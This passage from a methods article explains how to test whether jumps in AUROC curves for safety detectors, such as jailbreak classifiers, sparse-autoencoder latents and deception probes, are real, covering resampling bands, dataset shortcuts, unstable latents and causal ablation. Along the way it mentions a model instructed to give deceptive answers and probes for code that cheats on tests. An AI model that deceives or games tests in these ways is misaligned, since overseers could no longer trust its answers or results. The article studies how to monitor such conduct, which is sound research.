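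Using only the left-out examples makes each curve noisier. With 50 examples per class, a resample leaves out about 18 per class, so the standard error of an AUROC of 0.75 rises from 0.049 to 0.082. The detectors also train on fewer distinct examples than the published detector, which tends to lower their AUROC. The spread of the re-ranked curves therefore usefully describes how the search behaves but isn't an exact 95% confidence band for the published curve.

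### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

Most plotted bands are pointwise, which means that each point has its own 95% interval. On a curve with 42 points, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value is much higher than 5%. It would be 88% if the errors were independent, though errors on neighbouring points usually correlate strongly. A simultaneous band contains the whole true curve with 95% probability. For fixed detectors scored on confirmation data, the band is

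$$A_k\pm c\cdot\text{SE}_k,$$

where $c$ is the 95th percentile, across resamples, of

$$\max_k\frac{|A_k^*-A_k|}{\text{SE}_k},$$

and $A_k^*$ is the AUROC at step $k$ in a resample. For 42 points, $c$ lies between 1.96 if all the errors move together and about 3.2 if they are independent.

A researcher who noticed a jump by scanning the confirmation curve needs a simultaneous confidence band. The band should be around the jumps $J_k$ rather than the AUROCs, because neighbouring AUROCs share most of their error. If the band at step $k$ lies above zero, that jump is significant even after allowing for the scan.

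### Where the largest jump falls

For each re-ranked curve, the researcher should record which step has the largest jump, the size of that jump and the feature added at that step. If the first step, which starts from 0.5, always has the largest jump, the researcher can exclude it and examine the remaining steps.

The three-feature example shows why these records are more useful than an average curve. In the 74% of resamples that rank $X_3$ first, forward selection adds $X_1$ second and $X_2$ last. In the other 26%, it starts with $X_1$ and adds $X_2$ second. The table gives the resulting detectors' population AUROCs, which exclude training and scoring noise.

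| Features | $X_3$ first (74%) | $X_1$ first (26%) | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

After the first step, $X_2$ causes the largest jump in both columns. The jump is 0.10 at the third step in one and 0.19 at the second step in the other. The average curve rises by 0.10 and then 0.08, so it looks almost straight and doesn't show the jump.

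Averaging smears the jump more when it can fall at more positions. If every curve has one jump of 0.15, equally likely to fall at any of five steps, the average curve rises by only 0.03 at each step. A smooth average curve is therefore not evidence that the individual curves are smooth.

Aligning the curves at their largest jumps before averaging would avoid the smearing, but it would produce a jump in the average even if there were no real one. With 18 left-out examples per class and errors that correlate at 0.9 between neighbouring points, the largest of 20 steps would average about 0.07 even if none of them reflected a real effect. The researcher can estimate this baseline for a particular detector by shuffling the labels.

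If the jump stays at one step but the feature there changes, the features may be near-copies of each other, and the researcher can count them as one cluster. If both the step and the feature change, and the jumps are no larger than those with shuffled labels, noise is the most likely explanation.

The share of resamples in which the largest jump falls at a given step isn't a confidence level. Finding the largest jump means ranking the steps, so the bootstrap has the same trouble with near-ties as it does with features. When the order is fixed and the jumps are estimated on confirmation data, pairwise comparisons solve this problem too. The researcher compares every pair of jumps, using simultaneous intervals for the differences, and drops any step whose jump is significantly smaller than another's. With 95% probability, the remaining steps include the one with the largest true jump.

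We can be confident that a curve jumps and still be unsure which step has the largest jump. Suppose the estimated jumps are 0.10 at step three and 0.05 at step six, with independent standard errors of 0.022. The first jump is 4.5 standard errors from zero, but the difference between the two jumps is only 1.6 times its own standard error, so either step could have the larger true jump.

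## What can go wrong even when the jump is statistically sound?

A jump with a narrow interval on confirmation data that stays at the same step in every resample may still not fully support a paper's conclusion. Resampling measures how results vary with the choice of labelled examples from one dataset. It can't show whether a feature only identifies where a prompt came from, whether another SAE trained the same way would lack it, or whether the language model uses the feature at all.

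### The feature identifies the dataset

Developers often train prompt classifiers on a mixture of public datasets, many of which contain only safe or only unsafe prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets into a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving six that were entirely malicious, five that were entirely benign and six with both classes. One of the benign datasets consists of Enron emails. A detector could classify most of these correctly by recognising the format of a business email, without learning anything about attacks.

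Ordinary cross-validation doesn't penalise this, because every dataset contributes prompts to both the training and test folds. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation does:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then pool the scores and compute one AUROC.

Fomin compared the two methods using logistic regression on the activations of four language models.

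| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with each dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Sampling noise can't explain the difference. With so many prompts, the 95% interval around Llama's 0.912 runs only from 0.911 to 0.915. But that interval applies to new prompts from the same sources. A claim about new sources has a sample of just 17 datasets, and the Llama detector's accuracy on them ranged from 43% to nearly 100%.

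Pooling probably accounts for part of the gap. A different detector scores each dataset, and the best threshold for raising an alarm ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A detector that gives low scores to all its prompts lowers the pooled AUROC even if it ranks those prompts correctly. However, the AUROC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655, so the ranking was sometimes poor too.

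To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained another detector on SAE latents from Llama and checked how much each latent's weight changed when a dataset was missing. If $w_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ in the full detector and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the latent's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a latent's weight falls from 2 to 0.5 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.25, however stable the weight is when other datasets are left out. Fomin calls a latent a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. Eight of these barely distinguished malicious prompts from benign ones. The other six fired much more often on malicious prompts, so they would have looked like good features in a simple comparison of the classes. One of those six kept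 only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

The 28% figure would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Retention is the lowest of 18 ratios, so one unusual refit is enough to make a latent look like a shortcut. Weight can also move between near-copies without changing the information the detector uses. Removing all 14 shortcuts only lowered the average AUROC on left-out datasets containing both classes from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. As with Advani's trigger phrases, other features may carry the same information. A classifier using the latents correctly identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from in 96.6% of cases.

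Removing that information more thoroughly didn't help. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also identifies attacks.

For a ranking curve, the researcher should leave out one dataset, rank the features and train the detectors on the rest, measure the jump on the omitted dataset, and repeat this for each of the others. If each dataset contains only one class, the researcher can leave out one malicious and one benign dataset together, which also avoids pooling scores from different detectors. This works even where Chaibub Neto's method of shuffling labels within each source can't, because a detector that has only learned to tell its training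 datasets apart gains no advantage on new ones.

Testing on a left-out dataset is too easy if a similar dataset remains in the training data. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. If a jump disappears on left-out datasets, the researcher can still claim that the feature improves detection on prompts from the original sources, but not that it detects attacks in general.

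### The latent disappears when the SAE is retrained

Stability selection repeats the search on new samples of examples but keeps the same list of candidate features. That is reasonable for text statistics such as answer length, which means the same thing in every study. SAE latents, however, are learned, and another training run may produce different ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did the matching once with the encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires, and once with the decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the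 reconstructed activations. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, each had 131,000 latents and shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding more latents reduced it. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

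A latent with a clear meaning can also fail to recur in another SAE. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy which passages activated the latent. Yet the latent's similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with similar decoder weights. Just over half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, typically on word fragments or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even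 when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable latents in one SAE together covered nearly the same part of the activation space as those in another, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often learn different axes for the same subspace. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. So this mechanism can produce unstable latents, although it may not explain all those in real models.

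Different axes can produce different ranking curves from the same information. Suppose an SAE has two latents at right angles, with independent noise of variance 1 along each, and unsafe examples differ from safe ones by 1 along the first latent only. If we ignore that real latents are usually inactive, the first latent has an AUROC of 0.760 and the second adds nothing. Another SAE could cover the same plane with its axes turned by 45 degrees. Each of its latents would have an AUROC of 0.691 alone, and the two together would reach 0.760. The first SAE's curve has a single jump of 0.26, while the second's rises by 0.19 and then 0.07. The first SAE's useful latent has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the second SAE's latents, so it would count as recurring even under a 0.7 threshold.

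Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers can achieve high consistency and should report it routinely. They measure it by the average similarity between matched latents and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of latents active at a time. Many latents could still fail to recur, since the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of latents had perfect matches and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

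The best way to achieve consistency is less clear. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But those SAEs had exactly as many latents as true features. In another test, where TopK SAEs had twice as many latents as true features, agreement between runs was only 0.77. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs were more stable than TopK ones on activations from GPT-2, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, only 0.3% of a standard SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 10% for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity, but the TopK SAE explained more of the variance in the activations (89%, compared with 83%).

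To check a claim about a latent, the researcher should retrain the SAE with a different seed, repeat the feature search and see whether a similar latent produces a similar jump. The researcher can also restrict the candidates to latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the most stable latents of several others and found that, after brief retraining, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. If the chosen latent doesn't recur, the detector's AUROC is still valid, as is the claim that this latent in this SAE separates the classes, but the researcher can't present the latent as a basic unit of the language model's representation.

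### The most interpretable latents change with the examples

Researchers may also narrow thousands of latents to the ones that seem most interpretable. Automated scores make this practical. One language model writes a description of each latent from passages that activate it, and another tests how well the description predicts where the latent activates.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested the reliability of four such scores on latents from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each latent, they randomly drew ten passages from the 100 that activated it most, generated a description and scored it. They did this five times. For three of the scores, the top 10 and top 20 latents from different draws overlapped about as little as random sets would. With 239 latents for Pythia-160M, two random top tens share only 0.4 latents on average.

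The average score can hide this. The detection score measures how well a description distinguishes activating passages from others, and on Pythia-160M its average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. Comparing the descriptions can also miss the problem. One latent received nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, but the correlation between its predicted and actual activations ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

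van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws. They suggest two minimum standards: at least half of the variance in scores should come from lasting differences between latents, and the top latents should overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. The overlap standard is lenient, since two top tens from 239 latents could meet it while sharing less than one latent on average. A latent that loses its place in such a ranking can still have a real jump in AUROC, which doesn't depend on its description. But the researcher would have no good reason to call it one of the most interpretable.

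### The language model doesn't use what the detector reads

A detector with a high AUROC has found information in the language model's activations, but the model may not use that information to produce its answers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's best latent predicted GPT-2's failures well, yet switching the latent off didn't prevent them.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to give deceptive True or False answers about factual statements. Their detector, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the model's activations), separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

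They ranked 16,384 SAE latents by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, then again by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for True over False. The top 100 in the two rankings had 12 latents in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. Finally, they switched off sets of latents by subtracting their contributions from the model's activations, and counted how many answers changed.

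| Latents switched off | Answers changed, main test | Answers changed, held-out statements |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings (shared) | 13–27% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The range in the main test comes from switching off between 16 and 54 shared latents. In the held-out test, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the 1,600 statements and measured the effects on the other half. The difference between shared and probe-only latents was then 3.7 percentage points, or about 2.4 standard errors treating the two rates as independent. Shared latents also had the larger effect across five repetitions with different seeds and samples. The difference is therefore probably real, but smaller than it appeared in the main test. Probe-only latents shifted the probe's own output more, by 24% compared with 5% for shared latents.

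Switching off the shared latents lowered the model's accuracy on 800 test statements from 40% to 33%, rather than making it more honest. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from True to False, which Tiwari and colleagues take as evidence that the latents push the model towards True. But the model had originally answered True to 710 of the statements, so most changes were likely to go in that direction anyway. The rates are less lopsided, since 12% of the True answers changed and 4% of the False ones did.

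Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed 18% of the answers, so the direction was relevant to the model. The problem was ranking latents by the probe's weights alone, which ignores how strongly each latent fires. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 latents using both alignment with the probe and activation strength. Switching these off changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned latents, and shifted the probe's output more than twice as much. Probe weights alone can be a poor guide to which latents affect the detector's output, as well as to which ones affect the model's answers.

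The latents that rank highest can also depend on arbitrary settings. A logistic regression probe trained on the same task reached at least 98% training accuracy regardless of how strongly it penalized large weights. But its top 30 latents under the strongest penalty had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with its top 30 under no penalty, which means the two sets shared about four latents.

To test whether the model uses a feature, the researcher has to switch it off inside the model and compare the effect with that of switching off random sets of features of the same size. For SAE latents, they should first check that the SAE captures what the detector reads. When Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe for code that cheats on tests, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and switching off latents barely affected the probe's predictions on the original activations.

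The result also depends on how many features are switched off. In the True-or-False task, the share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 shared latents, then fell to 10% with all 126 because the lower-ranked latents pushed the model in the opposite direction. A researcher who tested only the full set would have greatly underestimated the effect of the top-ranked latents.

A feature can improve a detector even if switching it off has no effect on the model. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to flag unsafe prompts. But the jump in AUROC then doesn't explain why the model behaves unsafely or give any reason to expect that changing the feature would make the model safer.

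## What should a paper that reports a jump show?

The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims about the jump. The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own evidence plus the evidence for the claims above it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This set of features predicts the label | AUROC with an interval, on examples that played no part in any choice |
| The jump is larger than the search would produce by chance | The same search rerun with uninformative inputs, and one paired test on confirmation data |
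| This feature accounts for the jump | Selection frequency, the feature's jump in random orders, and a check for near-copies |
| The language model uses this feature | The change in the model's behaviour when researchers switch the feature off, compared with random features |

Papers often claim more than their evidence supports. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains a linear probe at every layer of a model, describes a probe's success as the standard test of whether the model "has encoded a feature". Tiwari and colleagues' results showed that this success doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two questions by choosing layers for detection separately from those for changing the model's behaviour. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools,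 plots probe accuracy by layer and warns that the curves neither independently confirm the chosen layer nor measure causal effects. Any ranking curve drawn from the data used for selection needs a similar warning.

Searching over layers, like searching over features, can raise the chance level far above 0.5. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a detector for violations of written rules such as data-protection law. It measures how far a model's activations point in the direction from the average violating text to the average compliant one, at whichever of 17 layers works best on validation data. Its AUROC was 0.952, compared with 0.896 for a simple word-count model. When they put a random direction through the same layer search, the average AUROC was 0.71. A random direction partly overlaps with the true one, and the search picks a layer where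 the overlap helps. The overlap persists on new examples, so testing on them doesn't remove this advantage. The detector's margin over chance is therefore 0.24, rather than the 0.45 implied by a chance level of 0.5.

### The protocol in order of work

1. Write down the claim, the population it covers and the direction of the score. If the claim covers new sources of data, plan to leave out whole datasets.
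2. Count every candidate feature and every choice, including metrics, seeds, layers and tuning settings.
3. Separate selection data from confirmation data, keeping related examples together.
4. Run the search on the selection data and publish AUROC at every step, not only at the peak.
5. Rerun the search with uninformative inputs. Add curves for random orders and for orders re-ranked on resampled data.
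6. Report selection frequencies and rank intervals.
7. Name the jump in writing, then test it once on the confirmation data.
8. Report detection at a stated false-positive rate on both sides of the jump.

A paper should first report the direction of the score, because choosing the sign that favours the detector can hide a complete failure. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one probe on layer 36 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.956 on one diagnostic test and 0.000 on another. Flipping the sign on the second test would turn the 0.000 into a perfect 1.000.

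Some choices are easy to miss when counting them. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), probes trained on 100 examples per class had a cross-validated AUROC of about 1 at every penalty setting, so the choice of probe depended on the tie-breaking rule. Taking the first tied setting would have produced a direction nearly the same as the difference between the class averages. In a comparison with 2,000 examples, that simpler direction had an AUROC of 0.741 and the learned one 0.806, a gap as large as many published ablation effects.

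Separating the data is practical even when a study involves several choices. Sadhu and colleagues used 40% of their examples to compute the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for a single final test. They had also registered a criterion for beating simple baselines, and they reported that they missed it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) chose its layers in a pilot study and deposited the choice with frozen code when the main study was registered. Every chosen layer then passed the same checks on the new data.

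### An invented report

The detector, data and numbers in this example are invented. The detector flags jailbreaks using logistic regression on 21 features, with higher scores meaning unsafe. The researchers have 200 jailbreaks and 200 safe prompts from one source, and they put half of each class into the selection data. They run forward selection with one metric and fixed tuning settings, trying 231 feature sets. They use cross-validation to compute AUROC on the selection data. The full report would plot all 21 steps, but six are enough here.

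| Features in the detector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, selection data | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, confirmation data | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Before opening the confirmation data, the researchers name the two largest jumps after the first step. One comes from the entropy slope, which measures how the language model's uncertainty changes across layers, and the other from the share of rare characters in the prompt. Because they plan two tests, they use a 97.5% interval for each jump.

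To find out how large a jump could arise by chance at each point, they leave the features already chosen intact, shuffle the remaining features together across examples and continue the search. They do this 199 times and record the largest jump each time.

| | Entropy slope (step 3) | Rare characters (step 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Jump on selection data | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Largest jump by chance, 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.04 |
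| Half-samples that chose the feature by this step | 91% (14% at random) | 38% (33% at random) |
| Half-samples in which it caused the largest later jump | 72% | 4% |
| Average jump in 200 random orders | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Rank by individual AUROC, 95% interval | 1–7 | 3–21 |
| Jump on confirmation data, 97.5% interval | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.00 (−0.02 to 0.03) |
| Jailbreaks caught before and after, at a 5% false-positive target | 25%, 37% | 38%, 39% |

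The entropy slope passes because removing it from the full set and retraining lowers AUROC by 0.05, so no other feature carries all the same information. The researchers can write that adding the entropy slope to the first two features raises AUROC by about 0.07 on prompts from this source. They can't claim that the feature detects jailbreaks in general, because they haven't tested other sources, or that the language model uses it, because they haven't switched anything off inside the model.

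The rare-character jump fails the test, and the report should include that result. The interval makes a gain above 0.03 unlikely, though the test doesn't prove that the feature is useless. A paper with only the selection curve would have presented both jumps as findings and a peak AUROC of 0.90 instead of 0.83.

### The operating point

The table's last row is there because AUROC ignores the alarm threshold. *Beyond AUROC* shows how much this can matter. One of the detectors it tests, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts across the layers of a language model. On a family of attacks that add a special suffix to a harmful request, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-2 and 0.918 with Llama-3. At a threshold set for 5% false positives on real users' prompts, it caught 11.4% of those attacks with Llama-2 and 0.2% with Llama-3.

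Both results can be true if the attacks score just below the threshold. If every attack scored above 94% of safe prompts but below the other 6%, AUROC would be 0.94 and a threshold with 5% false positives would catch nothing. On Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11.4% to 100%. A feature that moved these attacks past another 2% of safe prompts would raise AUROC by only about 0.02 but could make the detector catch nearly all the attacks. Conversely, a large jump in AUROC can come entirely from thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable.

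The threshold also depends on which safe prompts researchers use to set it. With its threshold set for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model.

MTK's random seed determines its reference prompts, among other things. *Beyond AUROC* compares the seeds configured in the released code with other seeds. By average AUROC, the configured seed ranked second of 50 on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. Arbitrarily chosen seeds would rank this high about once in three million tries. The paper doesn't infer how the developers chose the configured seeds, but the result is a good reason to publish the spread across seeds. With Mistral, the configured seed caught every suffix attack, while the median detection rate across the 50 seeds was 30%.

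Setting a strict threshold requires many safe examples. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, set thresholds for 1% false positives using only 40 to 47 safe instructions at a time, so each threshold was just above the highest-scoring safe instruction. The paper treats its detection rates at these thresholds as indicative only. In the invented report, if the threshold flagged 6 of the 100 safe confirmation prompts, the 95% interval for the true false-positive rate would run from 2% to 13%.

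### What existing guidance leaves out

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for the standard error of a model's score, for paired differences between two models, and for the number of questions needed to detect a difference. In one example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions. The formulas assume the two models are already chosen, so they work for an ablation only if the researcher named the two feature sets in advance. The paper doesn't discuss searching for the comparison with the largest difference.

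*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the problem. Its 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning covers how researchers selected the reported model, whether they kept test data out of every modelling step and how they calculated uncertainty. The guidelines warn that trying several models on the test set and reporting the best gives an optimistic result. But no item covers how many features the researchers considered, how they ordered a ranking curve or whether another sample would produce the same features, so a paper could meet every item and still report an unstable jump.

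Later guidance mostly covers the evaluation of language models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separate data for exploration, tuning and final reporting, and a record of every setting tried and discarded. It also calls preregistration best practice. These rules would suit feature selection well, but the document applies them to prompts and model settings, and it excludes the interpretation of results. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the examples for final reporting, which may be too few to test a jump. With 20% of the invented data, the interval for the entropy slope would have included zero.

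*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software that picks suitable tests for small evaluations and corrects for comparing many conditions. The software can correct only for the conditions in the researcher's spreadsheet, not for features the researcher tried and left out. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. The same distinction applies to a jump, but the guidance covers estimating accuracy, not choosing features.

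A selected jump could easily satisfy the uncertainty requirements in several reporting standards. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for software-engineering tools, requires a confidence interval for each main result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks how uncertainty about the choice of model and the setup could affect comparisons. The conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks authors to name the sources of variation behind their error bars, such as the train-test split and initialization. Adding "choice of features" to those examples would be a small change that addresses much of the problem.

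### Objections

Researchers who are short of data for confirmation can fix their choices in advance, which removes the need for selection data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trains probes without a validation set because real examples of misbehaviour may be rare. Its spam detector reads a layer that earlier work had already found to be best, and the paper still tests its probes on held-out data. A researcher who also wants to search has to set aside labelled examples for the search or make a weaker claim. The other steps of the protocol require computing time rather than more labels. For example, repeating the invented search 199 times from the start would evaluate about 46,000 feature sets, which is manageable for logistic regression on 200 examples.

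A second objection is that ablations are exploratory and so don't need tests. That is reasonable if the paper presents them as exploration throughout, as *PRISM* does with its layer curves, but not if it claims in the abstract that a particular feature drives performance. Even for an exploratory ablation, the paper should report the number of candidates and the full curve, so that other researchers know what to test on new data.

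Large datasets make chance jumps smaller, but related examples add less information than independent ones. In Miller's example, a reading test had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. Jailbreaks built from a few templates could have the same problem. More data also won't stop forward selection and backward elimination from producing different curves, as they did in the three-feature example, which had no sampling error. If the data come from unrepresentative sources, a larger sample narrows the interval without reducing the bias, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

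### A minimum for small studies

A study with only a few dozen examples of the rarer class can't carry out the whole protocol. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains probes to predict when an AI assistant should intervene, uses less demanding controls: a text-only baseline, shuffled labels averaged over five seeds, and layer selection inside the training data. With a few additions, these controls are a reasonable minimum for a ranking curve.

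1. Fix the sign and the metric in advance, and report the number of candidate features.
2. Repeat the whole search inside each cross-validation fold.
3. Shuffle the labels 19 times, the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05, rerunning everything each time, and show all 19 results.
4. Compare the detector with a simple baseline, such as text length or word counts.
5. Draw about 20 random-order curves behind the ranked one.
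6. Release each example's label and its score at every step, so that others can run paired tests, as they can with Mittal and Mittal's audit.

These controls can show that the features predict the label, but the paper should present any later jump as a hypothesis.

Even intervals stop being useful when the sample is too small. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100. Those limits come from simulations of ordinary scores, not AUROC, so they are only a rough guide. For a detector, it makes sense to apply them to the smaller class. In *PRISM*, all the positive examples in one validation set came from a single family of test cases, and 3,491 of 10,000 bootstrap resamples contained only one class, which left the accuracy measure undefined. With so few positives, researchers should list each one with its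 score before and after the jump.
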